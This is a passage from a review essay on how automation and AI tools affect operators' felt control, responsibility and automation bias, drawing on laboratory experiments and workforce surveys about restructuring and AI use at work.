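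Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain an operator's sense of agency. That is plausible for steering, but "90% automation" here means a 90% cut in tracking error, not that the computer made nine decisions in ten. No participant was only monitoring, because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. A non-significant difference among thirty people also does not prove that felt control was unchanged.

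A balloon game produced a decline more like Berberian's. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 43 undergraduates inflate balloons on a screen. Participants earned a little for each pump but lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. The computer did the pumping, and participants could stop it whenever they liked. The four automation levels differed only in how the pumping began:

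- With no automation, participants pressed any key at any time.
- At the low level, the computer specified the key.
- At the medium level, it also set a two-second limit for pressing it.
- At the high level, pumping began by itself.

Participants felt less in control and took fewer risks at higher levels of automation. At every level, they still decided when to stop, which was the only decision that affected their earnings, so their feeling of control fell as they lost choices that barely mattered. However, they read before each trial how the pumping would start, so Wen and colleagues' warning about ratings applies.

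The feeling of control may also change unevenly as a system becomes more autonomous. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), ratings of control fell mainly in the middle of the robot's range of autonomy, with small differences near either end.

Felt control probably depends more on what the automation takes over than on how much. Participants lost felt control early when the system visibly made choices for them, and late when it smoothed movements they were still making, so neither a steady decline nor a loss only when the last human contribution goes is a general rule. Ueda's participants also didn't know they were being helped, which may have delayed the loss, although Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance raised felt control even among people who knew about it. Coding agents and recommendation tools make choices, so the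 flight simulator experiment is probably the better guide to them.

### Reliable and unreliable assistance

A tool's reliability could affect operators' feeling of control even if the division of work stays the same. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) tested this. Participants had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others they had to press the key the system selected. The system was correct more often in some conditions than in others, and on half the trials it displayed its confidence in its choice. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay.

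The 34 people in the analysis showed the strongest binding with the least reliable system, underestimating the delay by about 159 milliseconds on average, compared with 127 for the most reliable system. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that people put more mental effort into a task when they know the system may be wrong, and that binding reflects this effort. They also report a stronger sense of agency when the system displayed its confidence, but the display had no significant overall effect on binding.

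Another result is hard to reconcile with the flight-simulator study. When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger on trials where it imposed the choice (156 milliseconds) than on trials where participants chose freely (121 milliseconds). If binding simply measured felt control, it should have been weaker on the imposed trials.

When a decision aid was more reliable, Chen and Zhang found that people rated their control higher, whereas Vantrepotte and colleagues found weaker binding. These findings are compatible if people with a reliable tool feel more in control but put in less effort. In that case, an overseer who reports feeling in control may be less prepared to catch an error than one who doesn't. This is speculative, because the tasks differed and neither team used both measures.

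Other researchers also question what binding measures. Wen and colleagues report that it agrees with ratings in some studies but not in others. They suggest that ratings draw more on inference and expectation, while binding may reflect how a causal link alters the perception of time. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) found that binding weakened as people learned when to act, but only under certain kinds of feedback. The paper calls binding a "widely used, though debated" measure, and Haggard also co-authored the flight-simulator study. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding reflected agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. If that also applies to supervision, time estimates may be a poor way to study people who oversee AI.

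### Feeling in control without having it

Designers can make people feel more in control without giving them more influence. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked 24 volunteers to press a brake key to stop a moving circle near a target. The volunteers were warned that the system would often stop the circle whatever they did. The key had no effect on where the circle stopped in 90 of every 105 trials. In half of those trials, the circle flashed white when the volunteer pressed the key.

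Volunteers rated how far they had stopped the circle themselves, from 0 to 10. On automatic trials, the flash raised the average rating from 5.82 to 6.08. A flash at a random moment lowered it from 5.91 to 5.54, so the increase was not merely due to the flash attracting attention. In a second experiment, a flash of the circle again raised the rating, from 5.07 to 5.51, while a square that appeared above the circle had no significant effect. In a third experiment, the volunteers knew that the brake always worked, and the flash made no difference.

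The flash had a small effect. The ratings without it are more remarkable, because people gave themselves nearly six points out of ten for something they had not done. When the key did work, they gave themselves only about one point more.

Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped most among people whose felt control had dropped most under automation. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they calculated both the drop and the gain by subtracting the same no-flash rating. Anyone who happened to give a low no-flash rating would therefore show a large drop and a large gain.

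The plant operator's screen could use the same trick. If the whole display lit up whenever she accepted a recommendation, she might feel more in control without being any better able to judge the advice. The redesign might then look like a success in a survey of operators. To find out whether they had more actual control, her employer would have to test whether they could stop more bad recommendations. Nakashima and Kumada warn that an illusory sense of agency could lead to careless behaviour and accidents. They do not expect the effect to help people who only watch a system, since those people take no action for the display to respond to.

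### Taking over after a failure

Many of these researchers care about felt control because they hope it will keep operators ready to intervene. They worry about the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have been relying on automation are slow or ineffective at taking over when it fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) attribute this problem to a possible loss of skill and to a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next.

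Researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while using the system. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Unlike Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, this explanation doesn't require months of disuse, so a skilled operator could lose situation awareness on her first day with a new tool.

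Keeping an operator physically busy may not prevent this. Wen and colleagues describe a driving study in which a supervision system successfully reminded people to hold the wheel and watch the road, but they still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. They lacked mental engagement, which holding a steering wheel or pressing an approval button does not guarantee.

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a reduced sense of agency contributes to the problem, partly because people pay closer attention to events they control. But the agency experiments did not require anyone to take over from a failed system, so they can't show that people who feel more in control recover faster. The brake-key experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since the flash made people feel more in control without giving them any information about where the circle would stop. *Level of automation effects on performance,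 situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores a more substantial remedy, which is to keep the person involved by having them share the task with the computer at intermediate levels of automation.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, used a task much closer to control-room work. Their 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each volunteer dealt with three faults, in order of expected difficulty.

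*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared four groups. Three had alarms coloured by urgency, with either paper procedures, on-screen procedures, or on-screen procedures and an AI suggestion box. The fourth had paper procedures and uncoloured alarms. The AI could predict a failure before the alarm sounded, identify its cause and recommend an exact controller value, but the operator had to enter the value by hand.

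The researchers measured workload and situation awareness with questionnaires, and also asked the volunteers about the situation while they worked. They recorded eye movements, heart rate, skin temperature, skin conductance and every action in the simulator. But they compared the groups only on how well 84 of the volunteers felt that the alarm list, alarm priorities and procedures had supported them.

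Coloured alarms clearly raised ratings of support for telling alarm priorities apart. In the easiest scenario, people with paper procedures gave an average rating of 4.38 with the colours and 2.81 without them. (The paper describes the rating scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another.) The AI did not significantly change ratings of the procedures, which averaged 3.10 with the AI and 3.32 without it in the hardest scenario. These ratings are weak evidence about the value of the AI itself, because the question was about the procedures, and some people with the AI did not use the procedures.

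*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time and were least able to check it. Others tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and abandoned the AI. Several did not notice the suggestions immediately.

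Clear instructions were not always enough either. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told people to concentrate on the reactor alarm while other alarms were sounding, and none of them concentrated on it exclusively. They knew what the supervisor wanted, but the display kept showing them other things to do.

Neither paper reports how much control people felt, so it is unknown whether those with the AI felt less in control than those with a paper manual. Everyone faced the scenarios in the same order, so tiredness as well as difficulty could have lowered ratings in the last one. Amazu and colleagues recommend repeating the work with real control-room operators.

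The same need is greater for the agency experiments, in which students and other people without relevant training performed tasks lasting seconds. Experienced operators might notice sooner than novices when they are no longer causing a result. But they also work with the same tool for months and may stop noticing which choices it makes for them. Even the recent experiments by Chen and Zhang used undergraduates and a balloon game, and there is little evidence on how much control professionals feel when they supervise current AI tools.

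## Experiments on how responsible supervisors feel

The agency experiments measured participants' sense of causing or controlling an event, not how responsible they felt for what followed. Other researchers have asked people how responsible they felt after a failure, or have tested whether holding people accountable for their decisions makes them check the machine more carefully.

### One option or several

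The drone experiment mentioned earlier is the most direct test. 274 people recruited online each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle ahead. For each situation, they watched a 40-second video from the drone, along with its sensor readings. Ten seconds before the video ended, a sound signalled the problem and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Participants then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, which included flying higher and landing immediately.

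In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it did not recommend, so participants could not select them. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions. In each of the first nine situations, exactly one action would save the drone and the AI never greyed it out, so people with a single option always had the right one. In the groups with two or four options, the other options were wrong answers that people in an earlier study had often chosen.

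The researchers rigged the tenth situation so that every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Otherwise, people with one option might never have seen a crash they could be asked about. Afterwards, all participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

*Don't blame me* reports that people with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Ratings did not differ significantly among the other three groups. The one-option group also decided fastest and most accurately. It is less clear whether these participants blamed the AI instead. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

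The one-option group was accurate because the AI made no mistakes in the first nine situations, so the group's members could hardly choose wrongly. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the right action, limiting them to one option would have caused crashes.

The record may also have influenced how people judged the final crash. People with one option had seen the AI work nine times, so they probably saw the crash as the AI's failure. Many people with more options had already crashed a drone by choosing badly, and could easily have seen the last crash as another mistake of their own. So some of the difference in felt responsibility may come from experience with the AI rather than from the lack of choice. Testing this would require another one-option group whose AI had failed before.

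In the last situation, people with two or more options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. The appearance of a choice seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as overseers keep a meaningful choice. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" instead, which are options that cannot improve the outcome. They argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices is ineffective and should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

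Their own last trial suggests the trick could work. Two useless settings next to each recommendation might make the plant operator feel more responsible for a spoiled batch, just as a flashing display might make her feel more in control, without either helping her prevent the spoiled batch.

The effect of restriction on perceived control grew with experience. Faas and colleagues asked people about their autonomy after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth situations. After the first, people with six options rated their autonomy about 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one option, but the difference was not significant. After the ninth, before the rigged crash, the gap had grown to about 0.88 points. People with one option also came to see the task as less meaningful, although they enjoyed it about as much as the others. A short trial of a new tool could therefore miss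 some of its effect on users.

Among participants with a real choice, those who felt more autonomous chose the right action more often, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. However, they may have felt more autonomous because they had saved drones. The experiment also cannot show whether people who feel less responsible do worse oversight, because the one-option group had no errors to catch in the first nine situations and could have done nothing to help in the tenth. It measured felt responsibility with a single question, which it put to people without relevant expertise after a simulated crash that harmed nobody.

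### Judging one's own contribution

The drone experiment varied how many options people had. Douer and Meyer instead varied how good people and their automated aid were at a task, to test the calculations described earlier. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students acted as quality inspectors, judging items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could be certain. A red or green square showed the aid's verdict, and the student accepted or rejected the item.

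Half of the students had a hard task, in which the heights overlapped a lot, and the other half had an easy one. Everyone worked with two aids, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. Without help, an ideal inspector would have been as accurate as the weaker aid on the hard task and the stronger aid on the easy one. For each combination of task and aid, Douer and Meyer compared three measures of the students' contribution to the decisions. The predicted contribution is the share of the decision that their formula assigns to a perfectly rational person, and the measured contribution applies the same formula to what students did. The third measure is the students' rating of their own contribution, from 1 to 7, which they gave after working with each aid.

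| Task and aid | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weaker aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, stronger aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weaker aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, stronger aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students with the hard task and the stronger aid should have contributed very little, but they contributed almost four times the predicted share. As a result, they distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the aid did alone. Douer and Meyer attribute the excess contribution to students overestimating their own ability. In a second experiment, 30 other students also contributed more than they should have, at 43% where the formula predicted 12%. These results support the earlier objection that a high score can reflect poor judgement.

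In the second experiment, students also used an equally sensitive aid that was set so heavily toward catching defects that it flagged 65% of the good items. The formula predicted that they would contribute 73%, because this setting differed so much from their own priorities, and they contributed 85%. They noticed the difference, rating their contribution at 4.2 with this aid and 2.3 with the one set to match their priorities.

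People were fairly good at judging when they contributed less. Average self-ratings and measured contributions correlated at 0.94 across the six combinations in the two experiments, although six averages are weak evidence of how well any individual judges. A further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. If the same is true at work, a manager who praises a tool could make operators feel that they contribute less, even if they overrule it as often as before.

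These ratings, which Douer and Meyer call "subjective responsibility", measure something narrower than felt responsibility. Douer and Meyer asked students whether they had used the aid's signals, whether they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without them. They did not ask who should be held responsible for a defective item that reached a customer.

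Douer and Meyer came closer with another question, whether a human "remains responsible for the classification process" when using the aid. Students with the hard task and the stronger aid rated this 4.3 on average, and their own contribution 2.5. The two scores aren't directly comparable, and after rescaling them, Douer and Meyer concluded that students judged other people's responsibility much like their own. But the raw scores leave open the possibility that people accept responsibility for more than they think they contributed.

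### An AI that acts before anyone asks

Operators may also feel less responsible if a capable tool takes the initiative. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian tested this in *The New Social Image* (2026) with four videos of an office meeting. A team lead talks with three colleagues and TAI, an AI system built into a speaker on the table. In one scene, the lead asks about holiday plans. The competent, proactive TAI suggests without being asked that everyone mark their plans in a digital calendar, which would show any overlaps. The less competent, reactive TAI waits to be asked, then suggests that everyone email the lead.

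Fifty people watched all four combinations of high and low competence and proactivity. Half supervised others in their own jobs and answered as if they were the team lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and judged the lead from a colleague's point of view. One scale, which Ghosh and colleagues call accountability, covered the lead's sense of duty and responsibility, so it is closer to felt responsibility than to having to answer to an employer.

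Responsibility ratings were higher on average when the AI was less competent and when it was less proactive, but proactivity lowered them only if the AI was competent. Among people who imagined being the lead, the average was 5.72 out of 7 with a competent AI that waited to be asked and 4.53 with a competent AI that spoke up by itself. With the less competent AI, the averages were 5.41 and 5.45, respectively. Competence alone therefore did not reduce how responsible they felt.

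The same people's ratings of autonomy followed a similar pattern, falling from 3.71 to 2.44 out of 5 when the competent AI became proactive. Perhaps they felt less responsible because fewer of the decisions seemed to be theirs, as in the drone experiment. Another possible reason is that some found the proactive AI's interruptions annoying. Participants also found it harder to imagine themselves in the scenes with a proactive AI.

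The software engineer's coding agent could wait for him to describe a task, or it could look for faults overnight and have finished changes ready in the morning. The study gives some reason to expect that he would feel less responsible for the overnight changes, even if he approved both kinds of change. But its participants only imagined a meeting about holidays and project updates, and none of them had to supervise the AI or deal with its mistakes.

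### How other people judge the overseer

Supervisors may feel more or less responsible than their colleagues think. In the meeting study, making the AI more competent lowered colleagues' average rating of the lead's sense of responsibility from about 6.0 to 4.8, but leads' ratings of themselves fell only from about 5.4 to 5.1. Colleagues might therefore think a manager with a capable AI is less committed than she feels.

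After a failure, however, observers often assign overseers more responsibility than their influence would justify. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) includes a case in which the automation completely determined the operator's actions, so the operator's calculated share of the outcome was zero. Outside observers still considered the operator much more responsible than that. In all three scenarios tested, people also tended to assign more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same position.

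Driving experiments had similar results. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, researchers asked people how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. Participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI to be more responsible, and to deserve more punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one.

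These observers may not be mistaken. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* points out that such judgements can take account of a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent an error, as well as what they caused. A shift manager who calls the plant operator responsible for a bad batch may mean that checking the settings was her job. He would be wrong only if he also assumed she could have spotted the fault in the time she had.

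### Automation bias

Employers care whether overseers feel responsible partly because they hope it will make them check the system, which people often fail to do. *Automation bias*, a study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines automation bias as the errors people make when they let automated cues replace careful searching and thinking. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. They make commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

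The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds in an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

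Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Excessive trust does not fully explain these errors, because students underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at about 82%, when the aid was right 94% of the time. They also followed its bad instructions with accurate gauges on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at the total would see an improvement and might not notice that people had become worse at catching the aid's failures.

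### Being held accountable

If overseers fail to check because they don't expect to be questioned, making them answer for their decisions should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). People held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Because the researchers imposed the accountability, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of conscientious workers would be. But it is old, and few people seem to have followed it up. Wilkins, who cites it in a graduate thesis as evidence that accountability can improve performance, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

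Mosier and colleagues got a different result with professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making these pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and made fewer errors.

A researcher's demand for accountability may change little for pilots because they already answer to airlines and regulators, whereas a student in a laboratory normally answers to nobody. The result for felt accountability is weaker evidence than it first appears because the researchers found it in an analysis after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. If so, an airline could not reduce errors just by encouraging pilots to feel accountable.

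The drone experiment supports the claim that a restrictive tool makes people feel less responsible, and the pilot study is consistent with the claim that feeling less responsible makes them check less. Neither study tested both claims. Researchers could do so by varying the operator's options and her accountability separately, asking how responsible she feels, and counting how many bad recommendations she accepts.

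Checking was also quick in Skitka's simulated flights, where participants could detect a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge. A software engineer may need an hour to find a fault in an AI agent's code change. Making him accountable could persuade him to look for it, but only if he has the time.

*Check the box!* (2023) reports a newer experiment, which used AI advice on which job applicants to shortlist. It suggests that automation bias may arise partly from diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task unconsciously leave some of the responsibility to others, including machines.

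They told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, and others that the system could make errors. The warning about errors led people to check the applicants' information more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. This is consistent with the result from 2000, because telling people that they are responsible is different from making them justify their choices to someone. The finding suggests that stating the plant operator's responsibility in her job description would achieve little by itself, and that her employer should also tell her how the tool can go wrong.

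## Surveys of workers through restructuring and automation

Laboratory studies of automated tools last minutes or hours, which is too short to show how a changed job affects employees over years. Repeated surveys of the same workforce can follow people through such a change. Three useful surveys cover reorganisations and staff cuts rather than new tools, so their relevance here depends on how closely an AI rollout resembles a reorganisation.

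### How much control and clarity employees lose

*The Effect of Organizational Changes on the Psychosocial Work Environment* has the largest set of figures. Fløvik and colleagues first surveyed employees of 66 Norwegian organisations between 2004 and 2013, depending on the organisation, and 8,965 of the 12,652 respondents took part again two years later. Both times, employees said whether their organisation had gone through any of five kinds of change in the past twelve months and answered questions about eleven features of their work, scored from 1 ("very seldom or never") to 5 ("very often or always").

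The table shows differences in average scores, in points on that scale, adjusted for age, sex, skill level and sector. The top five rows use the first survey and compare employees who reported a change with those who did not. The bottom three use the second survey and compare against people who reported no change in either.

| Change reported | Job control | Role clarity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
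| Reorganisation | −0.07 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Downsizing (temporary job losses) | −0.10 | −0.09 | +0.28 |
| Layoffs (permanent job losses) | −0.11 | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.21 |
| Partial closure | −0.08 | −0.12 | +0.24 |
| Partial outsourcing | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Any change, first survey only | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.14 |
| Any change, second survey only | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
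| Any change, both surveys | −0.15 | −0.13 | +0.39 |

A difference of 0.10 would result if one employee in ten answered one step lower on every question and everyone else answered as before, so the losses of control and clarity are small. Role conflict, which here includes a lack of resources as well as incompatible demands, rose more than control or clarity fell after every kind of change. Most employees apparently still knew what others expected of them but found it harder to do. A manager who only checks that everyone understands their new duties could miss this difficulty.

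Role clarity also varied with the number of simultaneous changes. Employees who reported one kind of change in the first survey scored almost the same as those who reported none (a difference of 0.02 points), while those who reported two or more scored 0.11 points lower.

These averages probably understate the effect on people whose own jobs changed. Fløvik and colleagues asked about the whole organisation, so they counted an employee in an unaffected department as having experienced the change. *Why downsizing may increase sickness absence* (Grønstad and Bernstrøm, 2025) instead studied individual work units, averaging about 20 people, in a large Norwegian health trust, using data on 19,173 employees from 2011 to 2015. It identified downsizing from staff records and defined it as a unit losing at least 20% of its staff within three months. Units usually shrank without layoffs, as managers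 transferred people, left vacancies open or let temporary contracts run out.

Grønstad and Bernstrøm compared each unit with itself in stable periods, so lasting differences between units cannot explain their results. In the quarter after downsizing, average control was 0.28 points lower on a five-point scale, nearly three times the difference that Fløvik and colleagues found for downsizing. The estimate is imprecise because few units had just downsized (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.45).

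The survey questions also differed. The health trust asked employees whether they could influence the amount of work they received and set their own pace, both of which become harder when a fifth of the staff have left. Fløvik and colleagues measured control over decisions about tasks, coworkers and clients, which may depend less on staffing.

Role clarity in the health trust did not change significantly. This does not necessarily contradict the figures for Norway as a whole, because the confidence interval for the quarter after downsizing includes a fall of up to 0.09 points, the same as in the table. Role clarity in the trust was very high, averaging 4.46 out of 5, perhaps because losing colleagues does not change what a nurse or a cleaner has to do. A plant operator who moves from adjusting settings to approving them has new duties, so the health trust may be a poor guide to how her role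 clarity changes.

The difference in size between the two effects on control matters for how an employer reads its staff survey. If a company of several thousand people gives a recommendation tool to one control room, the average scores in its annual staff survey will hardly change, even if every operator there feels much less in control. To see the effect, the company would need to look at the operators' answers separately.

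### Whether the effects last

Fløvik and colleagues conclude that many of the effects fade within two years. They suggest that role clarity, for example, recovers as people learn their new duties. When the researchers adjusted for employees' answers in the first survey, role clarity was still lower after downsizing and partial closure, and role conflict was still higher after reorganisation and layoffs. Job control was no longer significantly lower after any of the five changes.

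Adjusting for employees' first answers may make the effects look more temporary than they were. Employees gave those answers after the change had happened, so the adjustment removes any effect that appeared immediately and stayed. Without the adjustment, people whose organisation had reorganised before the first survey reported 0.07 points less control at the start and 0.06 points less two years later.

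Better evidence of recovery comes from people who reported a change in the first survey but none in the second. Their control and role clarity were close to those of people who had reported no change at all. The unadjusted figures may have stayed low mainly because many organisations changed again. But recovery was incomplete even without a new change, as role conflict was still 0.14 points higher.

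Employees who reported changes in both surveys had the largest differences on all three measures. For role conflict, their difference was 0.39, close to the sum of the differences for employees with only an early change (0.14) and only a late one (0.20). The same pattern holds for control and clarity. The effects of repeated changes therefore seem to add up, without each change doing more harm than the last. Murphy and Pepper (2003) offer an explanation in *Effects of Organizational Downsizing on Worker Stress and Health*. They cite a study in which employees' attitudes began to recover about a year after downsizing, and argue that organisations that keep downsizing don't leave time for this recovery.

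Several features of the Norwegian survey make these figures less certain. Each questionnaire covered only the previous twelve months, so the survey missed any change in the first year after the initial questionnaire, and some people in the "no change" group had probably been through one. The organisations volunteered, and 78% of the respondents worked in the public sector. Employees reported both the changes and their working conditions, so someone unhappy at work might notice more reorganisation and also give lower scores for control, which would exaggerate the connection between the two. Grønstad and Bernstrøm avoided this problem by using staff records.

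### Loss of control and health

Karasek's theory links low control to strain, so employers have reason to worry about these losses. Grønstad and Bernstrøm could test this at the health trust because its records also showed when employees were off sick. In an average quarter, 41% of employees had at least one absence of one to eight days. The probability of such an absence was 4.9 percentage points higher in the quarter after an employee's unit downsized than in stable periods.

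Control fell at the same time, but this did not explain the increase in absence, which remained 4.9 points when the researchers took control in employees' units into account. Adding role clarity made no difference. Employees' commitment to the organisation explained about 4% of the increase, or roughly 0.2 points.

Control may still affect health despite this result. Employees in units with more control had slightly fewer absences of nine days or more, although downsizing did not significantly increase these longer absences. In an alternative statistical model, the indirect path from downsizing to absence through control was significant. The researchers had to use unit averages because the staff survey was anonymous, and colleagues in the same unit agreed only moderately about how much control they had. If the people who lost the most control were also those who fell ill, the averages could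 hide it. Grønstad and Bernstrøm cite an older study by Kivimäki and colleagues in which reduced job control accounted for 12% of the rise in absence during major downsizing.

Even so, sick leave is a poor substitute for asking workers how much control they feel they have. Operators may feel less in control after a company introduces an AI tool, even if sick leave doesn't change. If sick leave does rise, giving them more control may not reduce it.

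Workers' control can also increase during staff cuts. In *Work characteristics and employee well-being within a context of strategic downsizing* (1997), Parker, Chmiel and Wall followed 139 employees who remained in an organisation through four years of planned downsizing. The demands on them increased, but their average well-being did not fall. The organisation had introduced new ways of working as part of the same plan, and according to Murphy and Pepper, these improved employees' sense of control. Employees whose control, clarity and participation increased tended to report better well-being.

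The researchers suggest that better jobs offset the heavier workload, which fits Parker and Grote's later argument about job design. However, the sample was small, with 139 people from one organisation, and those who disliked the new jobs may have been more likely to leave. Cause and effect could also be reversed in the individual results, because people who feel well may take on more decisions or rate their control more favourably. The study does show that downsizing does not inevitably reduce control. Trials that give some operators more control and compare them with others could test whether redesign caused the improvement.

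### Technology that gives instructions

The restructuring surveys did not cover the tools people used, but a German telephone survey did. In 2019, interviewers for DiWaBe (from the German for "Digitalization and Change in Employment") asked more than 8,000 employees of about 2,000 companies about the technology they worked with. One question was how often the technology gave them instructions, for example about the next step in their work, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

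Niehaus and colleagues analysed answers from 6,153 people, treating information and communication technology, such as computers, separately from machines and tools. Instructions were fairly rare: the average score was about 2.3 for computers and 2.2 for machines. Graduates received them least often. For computers, people without qualifications received the most instructions, but for machines, master craftsmen and technicians did. This last group probably includes many people with jobs like the plant operator's.

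Employees who received more instructions from computers or machines had less control in every respect that the survey covered. They had less freedom to organise their work, choose how to approach a task, and influence their speed and amount of work. They also repeated the same steps more often. These links were weak, though. The strongest link with freedom was between instructions from computers and the freedom to organise one's work. Its standardised coefficient was −0.15, which means that an employee one standard deviation above average on instructions would typically be 0.15 standard deviations below average on this freedom. The links with repetition were slightly stronger, at 0.18 for computers and 0.19 for machines.

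The links with well-being were inconsistent. People who received more instructions from machines felt more physically exhausted and more drained, but not more emotionally exhausted. People who received more instructions from computers were no more exhausted on any of the three measures, although they too had less control.

Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work with computers start with more control, so losing some does not leave them with a harmfully low level. Support from colleagues or managers might also protect them. Heavier work among machine operators is a weaker explanation for the difference, because instructions from computers were associated with more physical stress, while instructions from machines were associated with information overload instead. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that an employer should not infer strain from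 a loss of control alone.

The DiWaBe survey cannot show that automated instructions reduced anyone's control, because each person was questioned only once. Companies may instead find it easiest to automate instructions in jobs that already give workers little freedom. Only about 16% of the people selected took part, and the researchers partly corrected for this by weighting the answers.

The DiWaBe question about instructions also suits some forms of supervision better than others. It fits the plant operator, who effectively gets her next instruction from the tool. But the software engineer gives instructions to his coding agent, so he might answer "never" even though the agent writes nearly all his code.

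### AI that employees choose to use

A second DiWaBe survey covered AI directly, and its results look quite different. In *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) report on about 9,800 German employees surveyed in 2024. Those who had increased their use of AI over the previous five years had more autonomy than others, and their work was more complex and more intense. AI use had no significant link with health.

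*Employees Use AI*, a summary by ZEW, which helped compile the survey report, adds that these employees had more freedom to choose their tasks. They also faced more pressure from deadlines and performance targets, and more often felt unable to cope with the amount of information. Their jobs were more active in Karasek's terms.

The contrast with the first survey probably has more to do with who decides to use AI than with progress in the technology. More than half of German employees used AI at work in 2024, but most used it informally, without their employer having introduced it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report can ignore or rewrite the draft, and nothing happens until they act. The plant operator didn't choose her recommendation tool and cannot stop using it, so she has more in common with the people who took instructions from technology in 2019.

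Autonomy may also lead to AI use, rather than AI use to autonomy. Employees need some freedom to try a tool that their company has not provided, and those with higher qualifications tend to have more of it. Almost 80% of employees with a university degree or an advanced vocational qualification used AI, compared with about a third of those with no formal qualification. Giering and Kirchner (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and autonomy at work*, reached a similar conclusion with data from a different survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel. They describe the association between AI and autonomy as "merely superficial" and say that researchers cannot judge it without considering existing workplace conditions.

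A single score for autonomy can hide changes in opposite directions. *Digitalization reshaping job autonomy?*, another study from Germany, found that people who used smartphones for work had more say over their tasks and methods but less control over their goals and working hours. A coding agent might similarly give a software engineer more freedom in how he builds a feature, while his manager, expecting faster work, assigns him more features. A survey that averaged his answers about autonomy might show no change.

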